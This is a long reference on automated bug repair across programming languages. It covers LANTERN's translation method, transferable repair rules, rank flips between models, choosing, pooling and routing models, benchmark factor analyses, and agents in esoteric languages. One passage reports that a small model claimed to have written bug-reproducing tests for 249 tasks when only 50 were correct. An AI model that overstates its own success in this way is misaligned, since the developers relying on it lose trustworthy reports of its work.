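3. The model uses this record to choose a language that it hasn't yet tried for this bug.
4. It translates the faulty program, repairs the translation and translates the result back.
5. The system runs the original tests. If they fail, it returns to step 2, for up to 11 rounds.

One of the bugs was in a Python program that counts the numbers in a range with exactly one zero in binary, but took too long because it checked every number. Repairs made directly in Python kept this slow search. Working on a C++ translation led the model to construct only the numbers with exactly one zero, of which there are fewer than 2,000 below the program's limit. This faster method still worked after translation back to Python.

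Luo and colleagues tested LANTERN with DeepSeek-V3 on xCodeEval, a set of 5,068 bugs in 11 languages from the contest site Codeforces. Pass@10 rose in every language. Rust gained most, rising from 65.58% to about 87.7%. The paper reports this gain as 22.09%, which is in percentage points, since a relative increase of that size would give only 80% and LANTERN had already reached 82% after one round. The next largest gains were 11.3 points in Go, 9.3 in PHP and 8.9 in Kotlin.

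Some of the gain came from having more attempts. Translation beat repeated repair in the original language by 16.55 points in Rust, 7.27 in PHP, 6.96 in Go and 5.71 in Ruby. ChatRepair, which stays in one language but shows the model the results of its failed attempts, came closer to LANTERN. It gained 18.31 points in Rust, about 4 fewer than LANTERN, so most of LANTERN's improvement in Rust was possible without changing the language. LANTERN still had the best score in nine of the 11 languages.

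Translating programs back into their original language broke 7.56% of the fixes that the model had made in another language. But translation sometimes repaired a program by accident. For instance, a C program with a missing semicolon worked once the model had translated it into Python, which doesn't need one.

LANTERN depends on the model's ability to translate, and it helped much less with the small models in the HELO-APR experiments. With DeepSeek-Coder, its average first-attempt success rate in Ruby and Rust was 34.36%, compared with 31.17% for direct repair and 48.65% for HELO-APR. With five attempts, LANTERN's rate rose to 56.75%, close to HELO-APR's 58.00%.

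Whole projects are much harder to translate than contest programs, so on 300 Python issues from SWE-bench, LANTERN translated only the lines around the suspected fault. With GPT-4o, it resolved 110 issues, while Agentless, the pipeline that had located the faults, resolved 95. This suggests that the approach can work outside contests, but extra attempts may again account for part of the difference.

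### Written rules from Python projects

Written advice about procedure has shown signs of carrying over from Python to other languages for agents working on whole projects. In *XRepoSkill* (September 2026), Guo, Zhou and colleagues derived such advice from records of 12 models attempting the 500 Python tasks of SWE-bench Verified, all in the harness mini-SWE-agent.

XRepoSkill compares a successful and a failed attempt at the same issue, finds where they diverge and has a language model turn the difference into a rule. One such rule is to run the failing test before editing any file. It then checks other records to see whether attempts that followed the rule succeeded more often on the same issue. It keeps a rule only if the same behaviour turned up in at least two projects. This left 36 rules, from which the model selects up to three for each new issue.

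The two rules that models selected most often do not depend on Python. In 58% of cases, models selected a rule to reproduce the reported failure before changing the source code, and in 40% they selected a rule to list the places that use a shared piece of code before changing it.

Guo and colleagues tested the rules with three models on projects that were not in the original records. On 200 tasks from the first version of SWE-Bench Pro, the average resolved rate rose from 47.8% to 53.8%. On the 113 longer tasks of another benchmark, DeepSWE, it rose from 33.9% to 44.2%. The improvement on DeepSWE also appeared in the average of four repeated runs with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which was 58.6% with the rules and 45.6% without them.

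These averages include Python tasks. The published results by language compare XRepoSkill only with two rival methods, STAIR and Trace2Skill, which learned from the same Python records. The table shows XRepoSkill's lead in percentage points for languages with more than six tasks.

| | Tasks | Lead over STAIR | Lead over Trace2Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python, SWE-Bench Pro | 69 | −1.0 | 1.0 |
| Go, SWE-Bench Pro | 73 | 2.7 | 4.1 |
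| JavaScript, SWE-Bench Pro | 52 | 6.4 | 4.5 |
| Python, DeepSWE | 34 | 5.9 | 0.0 |
| Go, DeepSWE | 34 | 2.0 | 3.9 |
| TypeScript, DeepSWE | 35 | 21.0 | 10.5 |

XRepoSkill has a small but consistent lead in Go and JavaScript, and a larger one in TypeScript. Its 2.7-point lead in Go amounts to six more successes in 219 attempts. On DeepSWE, XRepoSkill and Trace2Skill tie in Python, so XRepoSkill's overall lead of 5 points comes entirely from other languages.

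This is good evidence that XRepoSkill's rules are less tied to Python than those of rival methods. But it doesn't show how much the rules helped in Go or JavaScript compared with having no rules, because the paper doesn't give the plain agent's scores by language. A rival method's advice could have made the agent worse in those languages, which would make XRepoSkill look better by comparison.

### How every model can gain and the order still change

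Even when some repair skill carries over between languages, the ranking of models can change from one language to another, because models can still differ in the skills that don't carry over. As an invented example, suppose that a repair requires a model to understand the fault and then write a valid fix, and that the two steps succeed independently. Model A understands 80% of faults in any language, and model B understands 70%. Both write a valid fix 95% of the time in Python, but in Go the rates are 60% for A and 80% for B. Extra practice in Python then raises each model's understanding by 10 percentage points in both languages.

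| Success rate (%) | Python, before | Python, after | Go, before | Go, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 76.0 | 85.5 | 48.0 | 54.0 |
| Model B | 66.5 | 76.0 | 56.0 | 64.0 |

Everything the models learned about faults carries over, and all the scores rise. But A still leads in Python and B still leads in Go. B also gains more than A in Go because it can turn more of what it learned into working code.

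Unequal gains can also create or remove a flip. A model overtakes a rival in a language if its gain there exceeds the rival's by more than the rival's original lead. This happened when Luo and colleagues ran LANTERN with two other models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Qwen2.5-72B. Both improved in all 11 languages, but their order changed in three. The table shows pass@10 in per cent for those three languages and Rust.

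| | Claude, direct | Qwen, direct | Claude, LANTERN | Qwen, LANTERN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kotlin | 75.94 | **84.47** | **92.89** | 88.21 |
| PHP | 81.28 | **81.55** | **99.23** | 93.22 |
| Ruby | **78.82** | 78.23 | 85.89 | **86.69** |
| Rust | **67.79** | 45.42 | **86.09** | 72.00 |

In PHP and Ruby, the models were less than a point apart before translation, so their original order was uncertain. The change in Kotlin is much larger. Qwen led by 8.5 points with direct repair, but Claude led by 4.7 with LANTERN. On 313 bugs, this 13-point shift is more than four standard errors by the same rule of thumb, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Claude gained 17 points in Kotlin and Qwen gained fewer than 4, although part of each gain may come from the extra attempts.

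In Rust, Qwen gained 26.6 points and Claude gained 18.3, but Qwen had started too far behind to overtake Claude. With LANTERN, Qwen kept its lead in JavaScript and also led in Ruby, while Claude led in the other nine languages.

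## Choosing one model, one per language, or several together

A team that repairs code in several languages can use one model for all of them, choose a model for each language, or have several models try to fix the same bug. Using one model is simplest, and the team can estimate from published scores how many fewer bugs it would fix that way.

### What a wrong choice costs

The table uses scores from Campos and colleagues, who tested 13 models in four languages. Each row shows a model that scored highest in one of the languages when the prompt contained only the faulty function. The scores are pass@1 percentages from the revised paper. The averages and gains here and below are this reference's own calculations unless credited to a source. The calculations for these four languages weight each language equally.

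| Model, and the language it won | Java | JavaScript | PHP | Python | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Java) | **22.69** | 11.71 | 13.60 | 7.59 | 13.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku (JavaScript) | 17.74 | **14.48** | 13.44 | 7.28 | 13.2 |
| DeepSeek R1, distilled (PHP) | 17.57 | 9.55 | **18.43** | 6.56 | 13.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash (Python) | 18.83 | 10.34 | 14.39 | **12.51** | 14.0 |

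Using the best model for each language gives an average of 17.0%, compared with 14.0% for using the best single model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, for every language.

A team that had seen only the Java results would have picked Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In Python, that model repairs 7.59% of bugs at the first attempt, while another model repairs 12.51%. The team would lose about two repairs in five, although a formatter might recover some of them. Over all four languages, choosing by Java loses 3.1 points, only slightly more than choosing by the average. Picking a weak model loses far more, since the larger CodeLlama averages only 2.5%.

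Choosing the best model for each language gains less in the experiment that included the failing test in the prompt. That experiment had only six models and a different selection of bugs. The best model for each language averages 46.3%, and o3-mini alone averages 45.2%. The failing test is not the main reason for the smaller gain, because the gain on the same bugs was already little more than 1 point when the prompt contained only the function.

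With the failing test, choosing the best model for each language raises pass@5 by about 5 points over using o3-mini everywhere (63.2% against 58.1%). All of the gain comes from Python, where the distilled R1 scores 63.87% and o3-mini 43.42%. A team making five attempts would therefore have needed to switch from o3-mini only for Python.

Choosing a model for each language can also give worse results than using one model throughout if the test conditions differ from the working conditions. On the 100-bug samples, when the prompt contained only the function, Gemini 1.5 Pro led in Java and PHP, and Gemini 2.0 Flash led in JavaScript and Python. A team that chose those models and then added failing tests to its prompts would have averaged 33.5%, nearly 12 points less than with o3-mini for all four languages.

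Scores for writing code can mislead in the same way. Chen, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-LLM Orchestration for High-Quality Code Generation*, tested three models on writing 164 short functions and on debugging faulty versions of them. GPT-4o was best at writing Python but worst at debugging it, at 88.4% against 97.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Grok 3 was best at writing Rust, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet was best at debugging it. The debugging order was the same in both languages, so a team that chose a debugging model by its writing scores would have switched models unnecessarily and missed the best debugger in both languages.

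The same calculation is possible for current models on the 13 less-tested languages that Dobrovolskii and colleagues studied. Claude Opus 5.5 solves 81.5% of tasks at the first attempt, and using the best model for each language would raise this to 85.3%, an apparent gain of 3.8 points.

### Winners scored on the bugs that chose them

All these gains are probably overestimates, because the same bugs are used both to pick the best model and to measure its score. A model can win partly through luck on those bugs, and that luck is included in the measured gain. The bias is larger when choosing a model per language, since each choice is based on fewer bugs.

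Suppose seven models each have a true success rate of 15% in each of four languages, with 100 bugs per language and one attempt per bug. The standard error of each score is 3.6 points. If half of the sampling variance is shared by all the models because they face the same bugs, the top model in each language will score about 18.4% on average, and the model with the best overall average will score about 16.7%. Choosing a model per language therefore appears to gain 1.7 points, but the real gain is zero because the models are equally good.

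Luck of this kind could explain the apparent benefit of switching between Opus 5.5 and GPT 6.1 Sol. Picking the better of the two in each of the 13 languages gains 1.8 points over using Opus 5.5 throughout. If Opus 5.5 were truly 3 points better in every language, and the measured gap in each language had a typical error of 8 points, chance alone would produce an apparent gain of about 1.9 points.

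The remedy is to choose the model using one half of the bugs and score it on the other. In this invented example, two models attempt 100 bugs in each of two languages, and the table shows how many each model repairs in each half.

| | Python, first 50 | Python, second 50 | Go, first 50 | Go, second 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 14 | 12 | 9 | 11 |
| Model B | 10 | 11 | 12 | 10 |

Across all the bugs, model A repairs the most in Python, with 26, and model B repairs the most in Go, with 22. Choosing the best model for each language gives 48 repairs and using A throughout gives 46, so choosing per language seems to gain two more.

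On the first half alone, A is also better for Python and B for Go. Using those choices on the second half gives 22 repairs, while using A for both languages gives 23. On the second half, A is better for both languages, so choosing per language from those results also means using A for both, and the two policies give the same 23 repairs on the first half. Over the two rounds, choosing per language gives 45 repairs and using A alone gives 46, a loss of one rather than the apparent gain of two.

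The result of a single split is noisy, so it is better to average over many random splits. Bugs from the same project should stay in the same half, or a model that happens to suit that project will have an advantage in both. The method is slightly pessimistic, because a choice based on half the bugs is less reliable than one based on all of them. Campos and colleagues have published their results and patches, so anyone could apply the method to their 13 models.

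*Agent-as-a-Router* (Zhou, Tang and colleagues, 2026) used one set of tasks to find the best model for each kind of coding work and a second set to test the choice. On the first set, GLM-5 led in bug fixing with 72.8%, ahead of Claude Opus 4.6 at 71.7%. On the second, GLM-5 scored 60.7% and Opus 4.6 scored 72.2%. Part of GLM-5's fall may come from missing results, which counted as failures.

Splitting a benchmark removes the effect of luck, but it can't make the benchmark resemble a team's own work. In *Scrouting*, NS, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) compared public scores with results on 100 Python bugs they had collected from 2026 repositories. They later tested three of the models on all 266 Python tasks in SWE-Bench Pro. The table shows the percentage of tasks resolved.

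| | SWE-bench Multilingual, public score | 100 new Python bugs | SWE-Bench Pro, Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | **72.7** | 55 | not tested alone |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 72.0 | 48 | **59.4** |
| Kimi K2.5 | 67.3 | 52 | 56.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 66.7 | **61** | 52.3 |

GPT-5.2 ranks last on the public benchmark, which has no Python tasks, and first on the new Python bugs. A general strength in Python does not explain this reversal, because GPT-5.2 also ranks last on the Python tasks of SWE-Bench Pro. On those tasks, Opus 4.6 solved 44 that GPT-5.2 failed, and GPT-5.2 solved 25 that Opus 4.6 failed (p = 0.029). The projects, the age of the bugs or chance may explain the reversal.

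### Pooling patches from two models

A team can collect patches from two models instead of choosing one. Campos and colleagues simulated this by drawing some of the 15 patches for each bug from one model and the rest from the other. They applied the usual pass@k formula to each mix, with c as the number of plausible patches in it, and averaged the results over 100 random mixes for each proportion. Every mix has 15 patches and k stays the same, so combining models doesn't add attempts.

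Suppose model A produces three plausible patches out of 15 for one bug and none for another, while model B does the reverse. Each model alone has a pass@5 of 0.74 on one bug and 0 on the other, or 0.37 on average. A typical mix of ten patches from A and five from B contains two plausible patches for the first bug and one for the second. Its pass@5 is 0.57 on the first and 0.33 on the second, or 0.45 on average. The mix does worse than A on the first bug, but its average is higher because it contains plausible patches for both.

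Pooling two models' patches cannot raise pass@1 above the better model's score, because with one attempt the pooled score is a weighted average of the two models' scores. A team that will try only one patch should take it from the better model.

The table shows pass@5 in per cent, first for the best single model and then for the best pair of models when one supplies two thirds of the patches and the other one third.

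| Prompt | Java | JavaScript | PHP | Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function only | 32.04 → 35.30 | 19.12 → 21.34 | 29.33 → 32.61 | 16.27 → 18.39 |
| Faulty line marked | 38.13 → 43.30 | 29.88 → 35.76 | 28.67 → 30.93 | 21.43 → 25.81 |
| Failing test added | 62.60 → 65.73 | 68.00 → 71.68 | 58.44 → 63.12 | 63.87 → 65.48 |

The paper's comparison of single models and pairs overstates four of these gains because it starts from scores below those of the best single model. For Java with the function alone, it starts from Gemini 1.5 Pro's 28.78%, although Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached 32.04%. The starting scores for JavaScript and PHP with the function alone are also slightly too low. The largest discrepancy is in JavaScript with the faulty line marked, where the paper uses Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score without the mark, 19.12%. This makes pooling appear to gain 16.6 points, but the best single model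 scored 29.88%, so the gain is 5.9 points. Correcting the starting scores reduces the average gain over all 12 cases from 4.7 points to 3.5.

Even the corrected gains are probably somewhat high, because the pairs were chosen and scored on the same bugs. But pairing helped fairly consistently. With the failing test in the prompt, Campos and colleagues paired the best model in each language with each of the four next-best models, and pass@5 improved in 14 of 16 cases.

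Pooling models can also repair fewer bugs than using the best one alone. In *Wisdom and Delusion of LLM Ensembles for Code Generation and Repair*, Vallecillos-Ruiz, Hort and Moonen (2025) had ten small open models each write ten patches for 525 Java bugs from Defects4J, but allowed only ten patches per bug to be tested. The best model alone repaired 112 bugs. The ten models repaired 205 different bugs between them, but taking one patch from each model repaired only 97. When two models were pooled, an even mix of their patches did worse than the better model alone in 17 of 45 pairs.

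How the patches were selected made a large difference. Choosing the patches most similar to the others repaired at most 25 bugs with all ten models, because the models often made the same mistake. Choosing patches that differed from one another repaired up to 167, compared with 112 for the single model. Some of that gain may come from extra attempts, since the system had 100 patches per bug to choose from and the single model had ten.

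The combined total of issues that several models repair is an upper limit on what a team could repair by using them together. In *LLVM-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of faults in the LLVM compiler, models that received the relevant files each resolved between 1.42% and 4.02% of issues, and they resolved 17.02% between them. A team would reach 17.02% only if it ran every model and could recognise each correct patch.

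### Tests to pick the patch and money for the attempts

A high pass@5 is useful only to a team whose tests can identify the patch that works. A developer who reports a bug often has no failing test yet, and weak tests become riskier as the number of patches grows. Suppose a wrong patch has a 2% chance of passing the tests. If ten independent patches are all wrong, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%.

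Models can write the missing test, but their reports of success need checking. In the system that NS and colleagues built, a small model explored each repository and tried to write a test that reproduced the bug. It reported success on 249 of 266 tasks. When the team ran the tests, only 50 of those reports were correct, and in 174 cases the test passed on the faulty code when it should have failed.

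Extra attempts also cost money. Cost per solved task is the total spent, including on failures, divided by the number of tasks solved. On the 266 Python tasks, Kimi K2.5 solved 149 at $0.19 each and Opus 4.6 solved 158 at $1.27 each. Opus 4.6 solved nine more tasks for about $173 more, or $19 per additional task. That may still be cheaper than a developer's time, but the cost per solved task alone is not enough to judge this.

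A cheaper way to pool models is to call the second only when the first fails. Trying Kimi K2.5 first and then Opus 4.6 would cost about $0.44 per task, compared with $0.76 for Opus 4.6 alone, and would solve at least as many tasks if the tests caught every failure. The actual cost would probably be higher, because the tasks left for Opus 4.6 would be harder than average. *Triage* (2026) proposes choosing between cheap and expensive models based on the quality of the existing code, then verifying the result with tests or other automatic checks.

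On the tasks in less-tested languages, GPT 6.1 Sol used an average of 1.75 million tokens per attempt, Opus 5.5 used 4.48 million and GPT 5.6 Luna used 13.01 million. Dobrovolskii and colleagues also report that Opus 5.5 solved 89% of the tasks at least once in three attempts, while GPT 6.1 Sol solved 82%. That 7-point lead is larger than the 3-point lead Opus 5.5 had at the first attempt, which makes it more attractive to a team that can run several attempts and has tests to choose between them.

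### Sending each task to one model

A router is software that picks a model for each task before the repair starts. NS and colleagues replayed several kinds of router, including a simple rule that chose the model by programming language, on published results from SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Multilingual and SWE-Bench Pro. No router reliably beat using the strongest model for everything. On SWE-bench Multilingual, the best router gained 1 point, which could easily be chance (p = 0.24), and on the other two sets the best router did slightly worse than the strongest model.

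The models mostly solved the same tasks, so routing tasks between them could add little. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a stronger model also solved about 91% of the tasks that a weaker one solved. Some of this overlap is unavoidable at high success rates. Two models that each solve 73% of tasks must share at least 63% of their successes. On the LLVM issues, where success rates were a few per cent, the models' successes could overlap much less.

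Routing also added nothing to the full system built by NS and colleagues, in which the small model passed its notes on the repository to whichever model the router chose. The system solved 159 of the 266 Python tasks at $0.23 per solved task, about as many as Opus 4.6 at under a fifth of the cost. But the router sent 263 of the tasks to Kimi K2.5, which also solved 159 when it was given all 266 with the same notes. The notes may have helped, since Kimi K2.5 solved 149 without them, but that difference could also be due to chance.

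A better model can make a router obsolete. On a set of repository tasks that included repairs, Zhou and colleagues' router resolved 62.5% of them for $53, while Opus 4.6 alone resolved 57.1% for $89. In a later run, GPT-5.4 alone resolved 75.0% for $41. The comparison is rough because Zhou and colleagues report 176 tasks, but the older percentages fit a total of 112.

Chen and colleagues offer more favourable evidence for using several models. Their system, PerfOrch, ranks models by language, type of problem and stage of work, then tries them in that order until a program passes the tests. It beat the single-model systems in all 12 combinations of benchmark and language. However, the evaluation covered writing and debugging short programs, and the system benefits from repeated attempts and reliable tests. This result is therefore weak evidence that choosing a repair model by language would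 help on whole projects.

### A procedure for a team

The published evidence favours starting with one strong model and making an exception for a language only when a team's own results justify it. A small trial cannot show which of two closely matched models is better, but if they are 2 points apart, choosing the worse one lowers the score by only 2 points.

1. Collect recently fixed bugs from the team's own repositories, in the languages where the team needs repairs. Each bug needs a fail-to-pass test, and recent bugs carry less risk of contamination.
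2. Run two or three candidate models on every bug in the harness that the developers will use, with the same prompt, number of attempts and spending limit. Decide in advance what happens when a model reaches the limit. In the SWE-Bench Pro runs by NS and colleagues, the harness automatically submitted unfinished work, which accounted for 33 of GPT-5.2's 139 solved tasks.
3. Compare the models bug by bug, counting the bugs that only one of them repaired. Have a developer read a sample of the passing patches from each model, without knowing which model wrote them.
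4. Calculate the cost per solved task, including failed attempts and review time. For a more expensive model, also calculate the cost of each additional repair. If two models are too close to separate, take the cheaper one.
5. Choose a different model for one language only if it leads there on both halves of the bugs and the gain is worth the trouble of maintaining a second model. Check first whether a formatter or a change to the harness would remove the difference.
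6. Repeat the comparison when a model, the harness or the prices change, and add new bugs each time. A provider can update a model without changing its name, so a small monthly run on the same bugs is also useful.

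## What rank flips say about general coding ability

Rank flips between programming languages are weak evidence against general coding ability. Two models can swap places between Python and Go even when one common ability accounts for nearly all the differences among a wider group of models. But a high score in one language is also weak evidence for general ability, and a model with a high average over several languages can still do badly in one of them.

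### Three meanings of "general"

People who credit a model with general coding ability may mean any of three things, and different evidence would count against each.

| Claim | Evidence against it |
|---|---|
| The model does well in every language | A low score in one language, on fair tasks and with a working harness |
| One underlying ability explains most differences between models | Frequent flips between models of very different overall strength, repeated on new tasks |
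| The model's skill extends to languages it barely saw in training | Failure in a rare language on problems that the model solves in Python |

One of these claims can be true when another is false. A laboratory could make a model good at 20 languages by training it heavily on each, and the model might still fail in a 21st. If every model did badly in COBOL, no model would do well in every language, but a single ability could still explain the differences between the models.

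Rank flips are mainly evidence about whether a single underlying ability explains models' scores across languages. If model A scores 90% in Python and 88% in Go, and model B scores 88% in Python and 90% in Go, their order flips even though both do well in both languages. A flip between Python and Java also can't test whether skill extends to rare languages, because every model has been trained on a lot of code in both.

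### How a flip fits with one common ability

The argument from rank flips is that if coding skill were general, the better model would be better in every language. The ranking of models changes between languages, so coding skill is not general.

The first step is too strong because it holds only if general skill alone determines a score. A little extra training in one language, tidier indentation or luck can reorder two closely matched models.

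The scores below are invented and average 50%. Each score is the sum of that average, the model's effect, the language's effect and the interaction between model and language, which is shown in brackets.

| | Model effect | Python | Java | Go |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language effect | | +10 | 0 | −10 |
| Model A | +21 | 83 (+2) | 71 (0) | 59 (−2) |
| Model B | +19 | 77 (−2) | 69 (0) | 61 (+2) |
| Model C | −10 | 51 (+1) | 38 (−2) | 31 (+1) |
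| Model D | −30 | 29 (−1) | 22 (+2) | 9 (−1) |

Model A beats model B in Python and Java but loses to it in Go. The squared model effects add up to 5,406 over the 12 scores, and the squared interactions between model and language add up to 28. Overall strength therefore accounts for 99.5% of the differences between models within a language, yet A and B still change order in Go.

Removing models C and D leaves the scores of A and B unchanged, but it shrinks the model effects to a total of 6 and the interactions to 16, so interaction makes up 73% of the remaining differences. Whether coding ability looks general depends heavily on how much the compared models differ in overall score.

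The single-function results of Campos and colleagues show the same contrast. Across all 13 models, the rankings in the four languages largely agree. Among the seven strongest in Java, overall strength accounts for only 23% of the differences in score, and interaction and noise account for the rest. Seven equally strong models would produce about 25% by chance, so these scores don't show that the seven differ in overall strength.

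### Common factors across benchmarks

Researchers have looked for a common ability in much larger tables of scores. Their main tool is factor analysis, which psychologists developed to study human intelligence. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) explains that factor analysis separates the variation that tests share from the variation specific to each test. A related method, principal component analysis, finds the weighted combination of scores that captures the most variation between models.

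A single factor usually explains most of the variation in models' benchmark scores. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that one factor explained 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks. In *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026), one factor explained almost 70%, and the analysis retained two others. In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), one factor explained 95% of the variation among ten models on 23 cybersecurity tasks.

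Even with a factor that large, many pairs of models can change order between tests. If two tests have normally distributed scores with a Pearson correlation of r, the share of model pairs that change order is arccos(r)/π. A factor that explains 75% of the variation on every test gives a correlation of 0.75, so 23% of pairs change order. At a correlation of 0.95, about 10% still do.

A wide range of models can also make the factor look larger. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) found that one component explained 90% of the variation among 19 models on five tests, including one of writing code. Newer models tend to be better at everything, and removing that trend lowered the share to 77%. On four of the tests, the share was 92% for eight models from 2023 and early 2024 but 64% for four models from late 2024 onward. Four models are too few to establish a decline, though a decline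 would make sense if laboratories had begun to specialise.

The number of components needed also depends on the choice of tests. In *Submodular Benchmark Selection* (2026), two components explained 90% of the variation across the 57 subjects of one knowledge test, but explaining the same share across a pool of 114 varied benchmarks took eight.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, collected public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks. Only 23.3% of the possible scores were available, so they analyzed smaller tables with no missing scores. Two factors explained more than 90% of the variation in these tables, but some tables had only six or seven models, and two factors can easily explain most of the variation among so few. The first factor tracked overall strength. The second distinguished coding and long-document tasks from web research and competition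 mathematics, so coding seems to be partly separate from other abilities.

They also used the two factors to predict missing scores. With a five-point tolerance on the true scores, the predictions preserved the order of 92.1% of model pairs. Under that tolerance, mistakes in ordering closely matched models don't count, although flips are most common among those models.

Several separate skills can produce a dominant factor. Krakauer separates the statistical pattern, which is well supported, from the idea that a single mechanism causes it. For example, a laboratory with more computing power and data can improve its model's Python, Java and Go, and the scores would then rise together even if the model learned each language separately.

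These analyses make a strong common coding ability plausible, but none of them treats each programming language as a separate test. Analyzing repair scores by language, with many models and enough tasks, would check for a common ability more directly.

### What one score can hide

The case against relying on one score is stronger than rank flips alone would make it. We can't be certain how well a model will perform in Go from its Python score, which may not even predict how well it does other kinds of work in Python.

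*AgentLens* (Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues, 2026) examines coding assistants in much more detail than a pass rate allows, though only in Java. Each assistant attempted 16 realistic scenarios, once with a neutral simulated user and once with an irritable one. The quality index averages the pass rate on formal checks with five scores from GPT-5.4 for qualities such as the end result, how well the assistant followed instructions and how pleasant it was.

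The six parts of the index all correlated positively across systems, with coefficients from 0.40 to 0.96. Podivilov and colleagues attribute this to a broad "quality factor", but some of the correlation may arise because the same judge scored the same sessions five times.

They then compared the index with 11 public tests. Across seven models, Spearman's correlation was 0.82 with APEX-Agents, which tests agents on professional work. Across 11 models, it was −0.41 with IFBench, which tests instruction following, and −0.25 with the telecom part of τ²-Bench, which simulates customer service. With 11 models, a correlation has to reach about 0.62 in either direction to be significant at the 5% level, so the two negative correlations are compatible with no relationship. The 0.82 just passes the threshold for seven models, but it is the highest of 11 correlations, so selection biases it upward.

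Podivilov and colleagues conclude that their index measures something that no single public test does. Part of what it measures may be the effect of the harness. Most models ran in the company's own assistant, where Claude Haiku 4.5's file edits succeeded 66% of the time, compared with 93% in Claude Code.

The ranking depends on the measure even within these Java sessions. Claude Opus 4.7 has the highest quality index, but DeepSeek V4 Flash passed the formal checks in 28 of 32 sessions and Opus 4.7 in 26. A difference of two sessions is too small to establish which model is better at passing checks. The pass rates also don't reflect the large gap in the judge's ratings of the end result, which were 94 for Opus 4.7 and 73 for DeepSeek V4 Flash.

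An average over languages can hide a poor result in one of them. A model that resolves 80% of tasks in nine languages and 10% in a tenth averages 73%, just ahead of a model that resolves 72% in all ten. A team that works in the tenth language would get about seven times as many repairs from the model with the lower average. GPT-6 Astra's average on MultiLangBench has the same problem.

### Four deliberately odd languages

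*EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) tests whether coding skill extends to unfamiliar languages by setting 80 short problems, such as adding two numbers or counting primes, in five languages that hardly anyone uses. The best models solved all 80 in Python and JavaScript, but the best result in the five rare languages was 11.2%, which GPT-5.4 achieved at its highest reasoning setting with up to five attempts and feedback from running the code. Showing the models three solved examples raised the average score by only 0.8 points.

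Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026), in *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, published in June, gave the same problems to six agents in four of the languages:

- Brainfuck's symbols are commands that move along a row of numbers and change them.
- Befunge-98 lays its instructions out on a grid, and the program can run through them in any of four directions or more.
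- Whitespace consists only of spaces, tabs and line breaks.
- Shakespeare programs read like plays, with characters who set each other's values by talking.

Each agent had a short guide to the language, a workspace for files and unlimited test runs. It could submit three answers per problem to hidden tests. The table shows the percentage of problems solved, along with published scores on SWE-bench Verified.

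| | Whitespace | Shakespeare | Befunge-98 | Brainfuck | Average | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, highest setting | 100 | 100 | 100 | 98.8 | 99.7 | 78.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 | 87.5 | 80.0 | 80.0 | 86.9 | 79.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100 | 70.0 | 80.0 | 15.0 | 66.3 | 79.2 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 88.8 | 21.3 | 13.8 | 6.3 | 32.5 | 73.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 81.3 | 7.5 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 24.7 | 73.3 |
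| Kimi K2.5 | 31.3 | 2.5 | 6.3 | 5.0 | 11.3 | 76.8 |

The averages span 88.4 points, compared with 6.6 points on SWE-bench Verified. The paper lists the Kimi agent under the identifier of an older model, Kimi K2 Thinking, so the lowest average may not belong to Kimi K2.5. Without that agent, the span is still 75 points.

GPT-5.4's near-perfect average shows that coding skill can extend to very rare languages, at least for short programs and with the right tools. The other agents' results show that a good SWE-bench Verified score doesn't guarantee this. For example, Sonnet 4.6 scores within half a point of Opus 4.6 on SWE-bench Verified but 65 points below it in Brainfuck.

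These results also support the idea of a common ability. Apart from ties, the agents rank in the same order in all four languages, except for one reversal in Befunge-98, where Kimi solved one more problem than Haiku 4.5. When Sharma and colleagues repeated every run twice, no count varied by more than two problems. Overall strength accounts for 82% of the differences between agents within a language. The remaining interaction between agent and language is large in places, such as Sonnet 4.6's collapse in Brainfuck, but it changes the gaps between agents much more than their order.

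The 88-point span probably exaggerates how much the agents differ in skill, because the 80 results in a language are far from independent. Many of the problems need the same building blocks, such as reading and printing multi-digit numbers. An agent that gets those right early can reuse them dozens of times, while one that doesn't will fail repeatedly.

A language can also be difficult for reasons other than unfamiliarity. The agents averaged 84% in Whitespace, their best language, and 35% in Brainfuck, their worst, even though Sharma and Chopra counted 2,028 GitHub repositories tagged with Brainfuck and only 125 tagged with Whitespace. Brainfuck is awkward to write even for someone who knows it well.

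### Python programs that write Brainfuck

The strongest agents often avoided writing Brainfuck themselves. They wrote a Python program that produced the Brainfuck code, a technique called metaprogramming. This invented function generates a Brainfuck program that prints a given text:

```python
def print_text(text):
    code = ""
    for ch in text:
        code += "[-]" + "+" * ord(ch) + "."
    return code
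```

In Brainfuck, `[-]` sets the current number to zero, each `+` adds one, and `.` prints the character with that number. To print "Hi", the function writes 72 plus signs for the H and 105 for the i. Python does the counting, which is tedious and easy to get wrong by hand.

Opus 4.6 switched to this method on the fourth Brainfuck problem, which asks for the sum of two integers. Its handwritten program of 1,884 bytes failed the hidden tests. It then wrote a Python generator, whose 24,500-byte output passed. It kept the generator's functions for later problems.

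When Sharma and colleagues banned generators, the number of Brainfuck problems solved fell from 64 to 27 for Opus 4.6 and from 79 to 29 for GPT-5.4. The ban also removed the agents' command shell, so they may have lost other useful tools. But the generator didn't have to be in Python. Opus 4.6 solved 63 problems with JavaScript and 55 with Rust, and GPT-5.4 solved 77 with JavaScript and 79 with Rust.

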